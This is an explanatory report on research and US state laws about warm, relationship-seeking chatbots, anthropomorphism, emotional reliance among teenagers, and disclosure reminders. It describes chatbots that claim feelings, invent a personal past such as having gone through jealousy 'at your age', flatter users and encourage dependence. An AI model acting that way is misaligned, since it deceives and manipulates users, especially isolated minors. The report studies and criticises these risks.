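The choice of topics may explain much of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues used a conversation about hurt feelings, where sympathy is welcome. Some of the conversations in *CompanionSim* were simple requests for facts, and people making them may be irritated when the chatbot responds to their emotions. The disclaimer also appeared in conversations without companion behaviors, so even this study doesn't test a warm chatbot that says it is an AI. The raters were adults reading other people's chats, and *CompanionSim* didn't measure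 reliance.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) measured reliance among about 200 adults who searched for information with either a warm or a neutral chatbot. The researchers recorded whether people agreed with the chatbot, whether they got the right answer and how they interacted with it. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot above the middle of the scale for warmth, at 4.78 compared with 5.66 for the warm one. Chatbots are apparently so friendly by default that researchers need to make a deliberate effort to create one that doesn't seem warm.

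*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that comes closest to real life. Every weekday for four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, to varying degrees. The relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user.

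On scales from 0 to 100, people with a relationship-seeking chatbot scored 6.0 points higher on sadness when conversations ended than people with a relationship-avoiding one. They also scored 2.7 points higher on reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acting on its advice and using information from it. The topic of conversation affected reliance more. People assigned to discuss personal and emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher than people who discussed politics.

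These adults found the two kinds of chatbot about equally helpful. The difference was 0.2 points, but the plausible range ran from 1.9 points in favor of the relationship-avoiding chatbots to 2.3 points in favor of the others. Kim and colleagues would have needed a narrow range around zero to support their claim.

People found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, weeks later. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations grew. An experiment with transcripts may therefore overestimate how long a warm chatbot stays appealing, and it can't detect an attachment that takes weeks to form.

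People with relationship-seeking chatbots also saw them more as a friend and less as a tool, by 14 points. After a month, they were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings, although most people still didn't believe it. Kirk and colleagues found no clear change in that belief in a separate group who had only one conversation. This is some of the best evidence that using a chatbot can change what people think it is, at least among adults. It makes it harder to conclude from correlations in surveys of teenagers that belief comes first.

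However, warmth and claims about feelings increased together in this experiment too, so it can't show whether an equally friendly chatbot that never pretended to have feelings would have had the same effects.

### A test of the statement itself

A better experiment would give teenagers the same warm chatbot with and without the statement. After a bad day at school, both versions might reply, "That must have hurt. Your ideas deserved a hearing." The version with the statement would add, "I'm an AI, so I don't have feelings of my own." Testing a cool chatbot with and without the statement as well would cover all four rows of the table above.

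In both versions, the chatbot's warm replies should be about the student, as in "That must have hurt," and should not include claims about the chatbot, such as "I care." A chatbot that says "I care" and then denies having feelings contradicts itself, and teenagers might react to the contradiction. Researchers should test such claims separately.

Teenagers would talk to their version about their own problems for at least several weeks. Researchers would measure reliance instead of ratings of closeness. For emotional reliance, they could adapt the dependence questions from the study of older adults' chatbot use, record late-night use, and ask whether teenagers still took their problems to friends or family. To measure reliance on the chatbot for answers, they would need a separate test in which some of its answers contained planted errors.

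The experiment would have to be large. With about 2,000 adults, Kirk and colleagues barely detected an effect of a whole conversational style on reliance, and a one-sentence self-description would probably have a smaller effect. If the effect were half as large, a similar experiment would need about four times as many people, or roughly 8,000 teenagers. A company with a chatbot for teenagers could find that many far more easily than a university. Researchers might need fewer participants if they recruited teenagers who already confide in chatbots, since the statement would change little for those who only ask for help with algebra.

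Researchers should also ask teenagers beforehand whether they think the chatbot has feelings. Many already know that it doesn't, including some who wrote on Reddit about being unable to stop using chatbots. If the statement reduced reliance only among those who had believed the chatbot has feelings, it would be working by correcting a mistake. If it also reduced reliance among those who already knew, it might be working by interrupting them, without telling them anything new.

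## Adult experiments that change beliefs about a chatbot

One-off surveys of teenagers can't show whether changing their beliefs about a chatbot would change how much they rely on it. Researchers can test this by giving randomly chosen people a different idea of a chatbot, or a different chatbot, and then tracking what they do. They have run such experiments with adults, telling them that a chatbot truly cares or assigning them a companion app for three weeks. Experiments like these are rare with minors, partly because few parents would let a researcher do either with their 13-year-old.

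### Three videos about the same technology

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three short videos or none. The videos shared a narrator and much of their script. In the machine video, the narrator explained how a language model predicts the next word. The tool video covered what the models are good for and how to word a request. In the companion video, the narrator compared talking to a language model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

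Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). Chen and colleagues sorted these into three groups:

| Capacities | Examples | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Remembering things, reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | Having intentions, being self-aware | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | Bodily states and sensations | 1.14 | 1.12 |

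Half a point is a noticeable change after less than five minutes of video. But an average of 2.15 is still near the bottom of the scale, so most viewers probably still doubted that language models have an inner life, though a little less than before.

The instructions asked viewers to base their ratings partly on what they had just learned, so some may have repeated the narrator's claims without believing them. That can't easily explain the whole effect, because the difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned. They found the same difference nine months later, in August 2025, with 604 new participants.

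The machine video resembles an AI literacy lesson, but it didn't clearly change how much people thought language models have minds. Ratings of emotional capacities were already so low that a lesson could reduce them only a little. Ratings of cognitive capacities had more room to fall, but a viewer could reasonably conclude that a system that predicts words can also remember and reason.

People who had watched the tool video trusted language models' output more than those who had watched the companion video (4.77 compared with 4.31 out of 7), although they saw less of a mind in the models. The difference may come from the scripts. The tool video ended with the importance of learning to "obtain reliable information", while the companion video ended with learning "when we can trust them", which is closer to a warning.

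### Did the videos change reliance?

The 604 participants in the second experiment also answered eight factual questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta. One question was whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by giving 7 seconds as the answer and later mentioning 30. The researchers counted how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

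| Video | Same answer as Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

Chance could easily produce these differences. The videos had an effect only when Theta contradicted itself. In those cases, people who had watched the machine video followed Theta 57 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for all participants.

Distrusting the self-contradictory replies couldn't help participants much in this test, because those replies contained the right answer as often as the others did. Participants got about 45 percent of the questions right with either kind, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is a more useful warning, since at least one of the two claims must be false.

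Beliefs may still affect reliance. People who rated language models' cognitive capacities one point higher agreed with Theta about 3 percentage points more often. If that link is causal, a video that raises these ratings by half a point should increase agreement by about 1.5 percentage points. The experiment would almost certainly have missed an effect that small, because each group's average was uncertain by about 5 percentage points in either direction.

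Ratings of emotional capacities, by contrast, didn't clearly predict agreement. This makes sense for reliance on answers, because someone asking how quickly food travels has reason to care whether Theta knows things, but not whether it has feelings. Believing that a chatbot has feelings could still affect emotional reliance on it, which Chen and colleagues didn't measure.

The second experiment also tested whether using a chatbot changes what people think it is. Participants rated language models either before or after working with Theta, in random order. Those who rated them afterwards gave lower scores for cognitive capacities, by 0.42 points in the companion group and 0.54 points in the tool group. Theta often contradicted itself, which seems to have lowered the ratings. But they fell in both groups, so the gap between the groups didn't narrow.

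### Three weeks with Replika

A five-minute video can't show the effects of using a companion chatbot every day. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, about anything they liked or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof, and the analysis covers the 155 who finished.

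On average, Replika had no clear effect on loneliness, social health (satisfaction with friendships, family relationships and daily life) or how people thought their task had affected their social lives. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the study would miss a small effect, such as a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, about half the time.

After one week, and again after two, the Replika users felt a stronger need than the other group for someone to talk to, for support and for company (1.95 compared with 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5). By the end of the third week, the difference was no longer clear. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a greater desire to connect with other people, but the questions didn't specify people, so a participant looking forward to the next chat with Replika could have given the same answers.

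Few of the Replika users became attached enough to keep using it. Four weeks after the study, 22 percent of those who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it for at least a few days, compared with 62 percent of the word-game players. But the researchers had paid these people to use Replika, and someone who downloads it because they are unhappy may find it much harder to give up.

### Why a mediator is weaker evidence than an experiment

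In Guingrich and Graziano's best-known result, Replika users who wanted company more on the first day saw the chatbot as more humanlike over the three weeks. Those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships and other social interactions. The researchers concluded that the wish for company affects social life partly by making the chatbot seem human.

A mediation analysis estimates two links and multiplies them. Here, people whose wish for company was one point stronger scored 0.54 points higher on anthropomorphism, and each additional point of anthropomorphism was associated with 0.30 points more reported impact. Their product is 0.16 points, a little over half of the total link between wanting company and reporting an impact (0.29 points).

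"Impact" in this analysis could be good or bad. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped them, but their social health scores weren't clearly connected to how humanlike they found it. They may have benefited in a way the social health questions missed, or they may just have enjoyed Replika and credited it with helping them.

The mediation result is correlational, even though it comes from a randomised study. The researchers randomised only who used Replika, not who wanted company or who saw Replika as humanlike, so some other difference between people could have produced both links. For example, suppose that half of a group of 100 Replika users are enthusiastic about new technology. Among the enthusiasts, 80 percent see Replika as humanlike and 80 percent say that it helped them, while both figures are 20 percent among the others. Even if seeing Replika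 as humanlike makes no difference within either half to whether a person reports being helped, 68 percent of all the users who see it as humanlike would report being helped, compared with 32 percent of those who don't.

| | See it as humanlike | Say it helped | Don't see it as humanlike | Say it helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Others | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| Everyone | 50 | 34 | 50 | 16 |

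In the bottom row, 68 percent of those who see Replika as humanlike say it helped, compared with 32 percent of the rest. A mediation analysis that left out enthusiasm would count this difference as an effect of anthropomorphism, even though anthropomorphism has no effect in this example.

Guingrich and Graziano asked the word-game group the same questions about their games, and some participants attributed a degree of mind to the games. In that group, each additional point of anthropomorphism was associated with 0.31 points more reported impact on social life, almost exactly the same as for Replika. Seeing a mind in a word game is unlikely to change anyone's friendships. More likely, some people choose higher numbers on every scale, which could also explain the Replika result. However, wanting company predicted anthropomorphism only among the Replika users.

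That first link deserves more confidence because the researchers measured the wish for company before participants knew which task they would get. It also refines Epley and colleagues' idea that a need for company makes people see humanlike qualities in things. Loneliness on the first day didn't predict anthropomorphism, but wanting company at that moment did.

A better test of the second link would randomly assign people to more or less humanlike versions of a chatbot. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes such an experiment with about 2,400 people. Compared with people who used the least humanlike version, those who used the most humanlike one rated it as more humanlike, but not clearly as more conscious, intelligent or competent. The effects on trust and engagement differed around the world. Even this design leaves some doubt about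 the mediator, because a humanlike chatbot may also be more pleasant to use, and people may trust it for that reason.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a larger and slightly longer trial than the Replika one. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations.

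None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that by the end participants were less lonely on average but also socialised less. Because every participant used ChatGPT, the researchers can't say whether it caused either change.

In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported small differences between the assigned groups after adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT. For example, voice users seemed less dependent than people who had spent the same amount of time typing. But the assignment may have affected how long people used it. If a voice is so engaging that ordinary users talk to it for 10 minutes a day, while only unusually attached people type for that long, comparing 10-minute users would make voice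 look safer even if it isn't. The unadjusted comparison, which found no differences between the groups, is more trustworthy.

People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, including greater dependence, whichever group they were in. Those who trusted it more or felt more drawn to it socially also tended to be more dependent. These findings have the same weakness as the mediation result, because the researchers set a minimum of five minutes a day but participants decided whether to continue beyond that. Distress might lead someone both to talk to ChatGPT for longer and to depend on it.

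The order of measurement makes the result for trust even harder to interpret. Participants rated their trust in ChatGPT and their perceptions of it at the end of the trial, and researchers first measured dependence after a week of use. So the trial can't show that people who already trusted chatbots became dependent on them. Relying on ChatGPT for comfort for four weeks could equally have made it seem more trustworthy.

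The dependence questions may also have missed a change in whom people would rather talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a later analysis of the same trial, found that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen to receive it. A person could become more willing to take a personal problem to ChatGPT without feeling distressed when it is unavailable.

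### Simulated users

Some researchers avoid the ethical problems by simulating users instead of recruiting people. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (November 2026) had language models play both the user and the assistant in 23,400 conversations. They measured the share of the simulated users' messages that treated the assistant as having a mind, for example by confiding in it or asking what it thought. Telling the assistant to be sycophantic raised that share by only 1.0 percentage point, and telling it to encourage the user's independence made no difference. The descriptions given to the simulated users had a larger effect. Describing one as anxious about being abandoned or unloved raised the share by 13.4 points.

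This is weak evidence about people because the "anxious" user was a language model following a short description of anxiety, and different models followed it differently. The same kind of description raised the share by 24.0 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user, but by only 1.6 points when GPT-6.1 Sol did. The conversations also had at most ten exchanges, so they couldn't show an attachment growing over weeks.

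Simulations may be particularly bad at showing how a chatbot's style affects people. Yan and colleagues cite a study by Cohen and colleagues in which an AI system's characteristics mattered much more to real people than to simulated ones. In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, real adults who used a relationship-seeking chatbot did become somewhat more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. Where the simulation and this experiment disagree, the experiment deserves more weight because it studied people. Yan and colleagues treat their own results as ideas to test in studies of people.

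### Which results might apply to teenagers

The finding most likely to apply to teenagers is that descriptions of a chatbot affect how much of a mind people think it has. Chen and colleagues found this twice, and nothing in their explanation depends on being an adult. Young adolescents also tend to know less about AI than older people, so they are less able to dismiss a misleading description. An advertisement that presents a chatbot as a caring friend could therefore affect them at least as much as adults.

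But teenagers have often used companion chatbots before anyone describes one to them. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, 94 percent of the adults had never used Character.AI, whereas 58 percent of the 11- to 15-year-olds in Kim and colleagues' study had used a companion app. A five-minute video may do little to change beliefs formed over months of conversation. The second experiment excluded people who used language models more than twice a week, as many teenagers do. This could matter because Anthis and colleagues found that American adults who frequently used AI liked and trusted chatbots more than others did, and saw them as more humanlike.

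What people learn about language models is only weakly connected to whether they follow wrong answers, and this is probably true of teenagers too. In the Estonian experiment, 18- and 19-year-olds who read about ChatGPT's limits were not clearly better at rejecting wrong answers. Too little schooling isn't the only reason, since most of Chen and colleagues' participants were university graduates.

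Assuming that three weeks with a companion chatbot would have no average effect on a teenager's social life is much riskier. Guingrich and Graziano's participants were 34 years old on average, and about 60 percent were married, living with a partner or in a relationship. Ten minutes a day with Replika is unlikely to disturb a marriage or an established relationship. A 13-year-old is still making friends and learning how to end a quarrel, and has more to lose by practising with a chatbot that never takes offence. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that people who see a chatbot as humanlike may practise habits with it that they carry over to other people. If so, the effect should be greater while those habits are still forming.

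Adolescence could also offer some protection. Most teenagers spend their weekdays around people their own age whether they want to or not, whereas an adult who works from home can go days without company. A chatbot may therefore displace less human contact for a teenager at school than for that adult.

The trials also required 5 or 10 minutes of use a day, while one Reddit user reported 89 hours a week. Adults in the trials had a researcher checking on them and an end date for the task. A trial of moderate use can't rule out harm from much heavier use at any age, especially in teenagers who chat through the night.

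Researchers could study how age changes these effects without assigning chatbots to minors. If a companion video or a month of conversation affected 18-year-olds more than 25-year-olds, and 25-year-olds more than 40-year-olds, it would be reasonable to expect even larger effects at 15. The existing samples include too few young adults to test this. Only 17 of the 470 people in Chen and colleagues' first experiment were under 25, and 49 of the 604 in the second.

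## Rules that make chatbots say they are not human

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. According to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), all twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system. The laws already apply in New York, California and Hawaii, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The requirement is based on the assumption that people will be safer using a chatbot if they are told often enough that it isn't human.

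### When a teenager gets a reminder

Since November 5, 2025, New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) has required companies to tell users of AI companions that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must show this notice when a conversation begins, though once a day is enough for this, and again at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The requirement covers adults as well as minors.

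California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, gives more protection to minors than to adults. If a company knows that a user is under 18, it must tell the user that they are talking to AI. At least every three hours, it must also remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". The company must notify adults only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. A 14-year-old who signs up with a false birthday may therefore never see a reminder.

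Other states chose shorter intervals between reminders. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* shows that lawmakers replaced a proposed three-hour interval with an hourly one for minors. Washington will also require hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*.

| Law | Applies from | Who must get reminders | How often |
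|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | November 2025 | All users | At the start, then every three hours |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Users the company knows are minors | Every three hours |
| Hawaii | 2026 | Users the company knows, or is reasonably certain, are minors | Every hour |
| Washington | January 2027 | Minors | Every hour |
| California, Adam's Law | July 2027 | Under-18s, or everyone if the company doesn't determine ages | "Periodically" |

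These intervals matter most for long conversations. A girl who chats for six and a half hours without a break would get two timed reminders under SB 243 and six under an hourly rule. If she chats for 45 minutes four times a day, she may get none under either. Neither New York's 2025 law nor SB 243 defines how long a pause has to be before the timer resets.

The laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (AGORA, 2025) defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. It is therefore debatable whether the bill covers ChatGPT, which many of the European interviewees confided in. California's definition depends on whether a system can meet a user's social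 needs. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots.

### California's new law and a six-month gap

California's governor signed Adam's Law on September 10, 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

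The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to repeat the AI notice "periodically during extended interactions" rather than every three hours, in language and a format appropriate to a child. By default, under-18s will be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day, so a three-hour reminder would never appear. Only a parent can change these limits.

The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from telling a child that it is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human", or that it understands the child because of a special relationship. Companies must do the same to prevent the chatbot from encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

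Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for minors, but the replacement rules don't start until July 1, 2027. The law takes effect on January 1 of that year and sets no later date for the deletion. Unless companies keep their reminders voluntarily, Californian teenagers may see fewer in the spring of 2027 than a year earlier.

### "Not human" and "doesn't care" are different messages

The reminders that New York and California now require correct the belief that a human is typing, but few teenagers seem to believe that. More of them feel that a chatbot understands them, as Nayla did, and they can feel this while knowing that it isn't human.

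An early version of New York's companion law, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), would have required companies to tell users in bold capitals that the companion was a computer program, "unable to feel human emotion". The law that passed omits this line, so companies can comply without mentioning feelings.

OpenAI's advice to teenagers, *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly*, addresses the subject more directly. One heading reads "AI can help you think—but it can't truly support you emotionally". The guide adds that ChatGPT "can't truly understand your life the way a person can" and urges anyone who feels overwhelmed to go to friends, family or a counselor. It also explains that ChatGPT can feel as if it "gets" you because it has learned patterns in human language. Many teenagers have this feeling, and a notice that a chatbot is not human doesn't explain it.

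The heading may be less convincing to a boy who felt better after talking to ChatGPT last night, because in his experience it did support him emotionally. He might find it easier to accept that a chatbot can be comforting but can't do what a friend can. He is also unlikely to open the guide during a late-night conversation.

The guide also gives advice about relying on chatbots for answers. It explains that ChatGPT doesn't pull a stored answer from a database, which would correct the idea that it is a "super searcher". But it calls AI models "very good at explaining why they did what they did". That is too generous, because a chatbot's explanation of its own mistake is newly generated text that can sound plausible without describing the calculation that produced the mistake.

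### The case for reminders

The simplest argument for reminders is that they reach users with a false belief during the conversation, when the belief matters, rather than weeks before or after, as a school lesson does. Even if only a few users need the reminder, such as a 9-year-old using a companion chatbot for the first time, the others lose only a few seconds.

New York Assemblymember Alex Bores made a different argument in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025). He said people may know they are using AI but still start reacting as if they were talking to a human. He thinks a reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached. This argument applies even to users who know what a chatbot is, as most teenagers already do.

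If Bores is right, though, the interruption could matter more than the words. A message like "You've been chatting for three hours" might work just as well. SB 243 combines a reminder to take a break with a statement that the chatbot isn't human, so if teenagers logged off sooner, nobody could tell which part was responsible. People learn to dismiss messages they see often, as they do with cookie banners, so an hourly notice might interrupt less each time.

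### The case against them

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued against mandatory reminders in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. Laestadius thinks it is a mistake to expect reminders to do much for people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation", according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

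Marika confides in a chatbot partly because it isn't alive. Reminding teenagers like her that it isn't human could encourage them to tell it more, the opposite of what lawmakers want.

The researchers' more serious concern is that reminders could hurt people who are already isolated. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* gives the example of someone who turns to a chatbot out of loneliness and becomes more distressed when told it isn't human. This is plausible, since some teenagers on Reddit who called their bots fake felt worse for it. Campos-Castillo also mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. We can't tell from one death whether reminders make such a wish more likely, but it is a good reason to be careful about when chatbots give them.

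The paper makes an argument but doesn't test it, and it doesn't reject all reminders. The researchers expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, says they urge others to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording is best. Lawmakers would most need this information when choosing between one-hour and three-hour reminders.

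The laws require a notice at least every three hours, so companies can already reduce the risk of bad timing by showing it earlier and restarting the clock. For example, a company could show the notice while a boy is asking about football, so that a three-hour timer doesn't go off just as he is describing how he was bullied.

Differences between state laws could also help researchers test the effects of reminders. In January 2027, Washington will begin requiring hourly reminders, while California's three-hour rule apparently lapses. Before and after the change, researchers could record how late at night teenagers in each state use chatbots and whether they still take problems to friends. This would work only if companies followed each state's minimum instead of showing everyone the same notice. Washington's law introduces other protections at the same time, so any improvement there might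 have nothing to do with the reminders.

### A label, a timer, a timely answer or a different manner

A permanent label is the easiest kind of disclosure to provide and probably the easiest to ignore. Character.AI displayed a notice in its chats that what the characters said was made up, but its users still wrote the Reddit posts about attachment. The label therefore didn't protect everyone, though we can't tell from the posts how many more teenagers would have become attached without it. In November 2025 the company went further and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters.

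Similar doubts apply to labels about accuracy. A post on a University of Oxford blog questions whether the label "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to protect users from the effects of seeing a chatbot as human. The post suggests that even a better-designed warning may not overcome such a deep tendency.

Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, also argues that a single disclosure is not enough if everything else about a chatbot makes it seem like a person. She wants disclosure to be "persistent and in context", and to cover what the chatbot can't do and what happens to the things a young person tells it. In a 2025 British survey she cites, 35 percent of 9- to 17-year-olds said that chatting with an AI chatbot felt like talking to a friend, as did half of the children with special educational needs or certain health conditions.

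A chatbot could explain what it can and can't do when the subject comes up, instead of on a timer. A boy who types "you're the only one who gets me" has raised the subject himself, so the explanation responds to what he said. A timed message might arrive while he is asking for a recipe. But the software has to recognize the right moment, and it could miss a teenager who never says anything so direct or lecture one who was joking.

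A company can also change how the chatbot talks throughout the conversation. Neugnot-Cerioli describes a two-day workshop where people from technology companies, child-safety organizations and universities wrote two replies to a teenager whose best friend is jealous of her other friends. Both replies suggest talking when everyone is calm and give her the same words to use. One ends by suggesting she talk to a trusted adult if she feels stuck. In the other, warmer reply, the chatbot claims it "went through jealousy in friendships at your age" and ends by asking her to report back so they can plan her next message together.

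Participants consistently saw the warmer style as riskier, even when the advice was good. The workshop's two replies were meant to give the same advice, but the warmer one leaves out the trusted adult, so they differ in substance as well as tone. The participants were also professionals, not teenagers, and Neugnot-Cerioli says the exercise can't establish long-term effects.

Still, the example shows why an AI label may not be enough if the chatbot also invents a childhood. It would make more sense to stop the chatbot from inventing one. Workshop participants agreed that systems for under-18s should never imply that they are sentient or have humanlike relationships. The participants disagreed about how much empathy a chatbot should express, because warmth might make a teenager more likely to seek help or more dependent on the chatbot.

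### Laws that change the chatbot's manner

New York has now made much of this approach law. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that the governor signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for under-18s on October 28, 2026. The ban takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will apply alongside the existing three-hour reminders.

Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a chatbot can't suggest to a minor that it is alive or has human emotions. It also can't imply that it has a personal relationship with the minor, flatter them or present something as its own opinion. The definition covers almost any system that holds an ongoing conversation, so it includes ChatGPT much more clearly than the 2025 law does.

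Both new laws also limit what a chatbot remembers. In New York, it can't use health or personal information that a minor shared in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. In California, memory of past conversations will be off by default. If Namvarpour and colleagues are right that a shared past helps a chatbot seem like a person, these rules may weaken attachment more than any notice would. But a girl who told ChatGPT about a panic attack yesterday would have to explain it again today.

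New York's wording could also restrict harmless uses. Read literally, the ban on suggesting that a chatbot is a "real or fictional individual" who is human would cover the imitation Glen Powell that a Latvian girl enjoyed. It might also prevent a history class from interviewing a chatbot playing Abraham Lincoln. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. That makes it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behavior.

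### Can a chatbot truthfully deny having feelings?

The statement "I have no feelings" is short, and a 10-year-old can understand it. The transparent chatbot in Kim and colleagues' experiment made a similar statement. But some people who build chatbots are not sure the claim is true.

Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) describes both positions. If Suleyman is right, the flat denial is accurate. If Anthropic's uncertainty is justified, the denial may still be true, but a chatbot that states it as fact claims more than anyone knows.

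A company that trains a chatbot to write "I don't have feelings" could probably have trained it to write the opposite, so neither statement is good evidence of what, if anything, the chatbot experiences.

California's law bars chatbots from claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion but doesn't require them to deny either, so a chatbot could tell a 16-year-old that experts disagree about whether AI could ever be conscious. The same answer is riskier in New York, where a new law forbids deceiving minors about a chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". That wording assumes chatbots are not sentient, and the law protects even "credulous and unthinking minors". A prosecutor could argue that "experts disagree" leads such a child to think the chatbot may be sentient.

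The abandoned New York notice denied only *human* emotion. Human emotions involve a racing heart and a body that can be tired or hungry, and a chatbot has no body, so someone unsure about machine consciousness could accept that statement. But most teenagers would miss the distinction, and would probably take the notice to mean that the chatbot feels nothing.

### Wording that is both accurate and protective

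A chatbot can also mislead by accurately saying that nobody knows whether it has feelings. A lonely 13-year-old who hears this may conclude that the chatbot might love her. But even if a model had some kind of experience, it wouldn't follow that it felt affection for her or missed her between conversations.

A chatbot can avoid the dispute by talking about what its words show.

| What the chatbot says | Is it accurate? | What a teenager might take from it |
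|---|---|---|
| "I'm not human." | Yes | It may still care about me |
| "I have no feelings." | Disputed | It doesn't care about me |
| "Nobody knows whether I have feelings." | Disputed | Perhaps it does care about me |
| "I'm a computer program. When I write kind words, that doesn't show that I feel anything." | Yes | Its kind words are no proof that it cares |

Suleyman and Anthropic could both accept the sentence in the last row. It also corrects the mistake most likely to matter, treating affectionate text as evidence of affection. It is longer than a flat denial, and a younger child might need an example, such as "I can write 'I miss you', but that doesn't mean I do."

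Some useful disclosures don't depend on whether a chatbot is conscious. A chatbot can't sit with a teenager at lunch or notice that she looks upset when she gets home. Telling her this gives her a reason to go to a person, whether or not she thinks the chatbot is conscious. Telling her that it has no feelings can make her doubt the chatbot without giving her anyone else to turn to.

The order of a chatbot's reply matters when someone is upset. "I'm only a computer program" is a cold first reply to a boy who has written that nobody likes him. The chatbot could first respond to what happened and ask whether anyone at home is awake, then add, "I'm an AI, so I can't be there with you, and you deserve someone who can." "You deserve" is as kind as "I'd like you to have" and doesn't imply that the chatbot has wishes.

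Adam's Law requires companies to test with children and parents whether safety features are easy to find and use, by January 1, 2028, and every two years after that. But a child can find a notice and still misunderstand it. Companies could also test whether children understand the wording, for example by showing the notice to a group of 11-year-olds and then asking the children whether the chatbot misses them when they log off.
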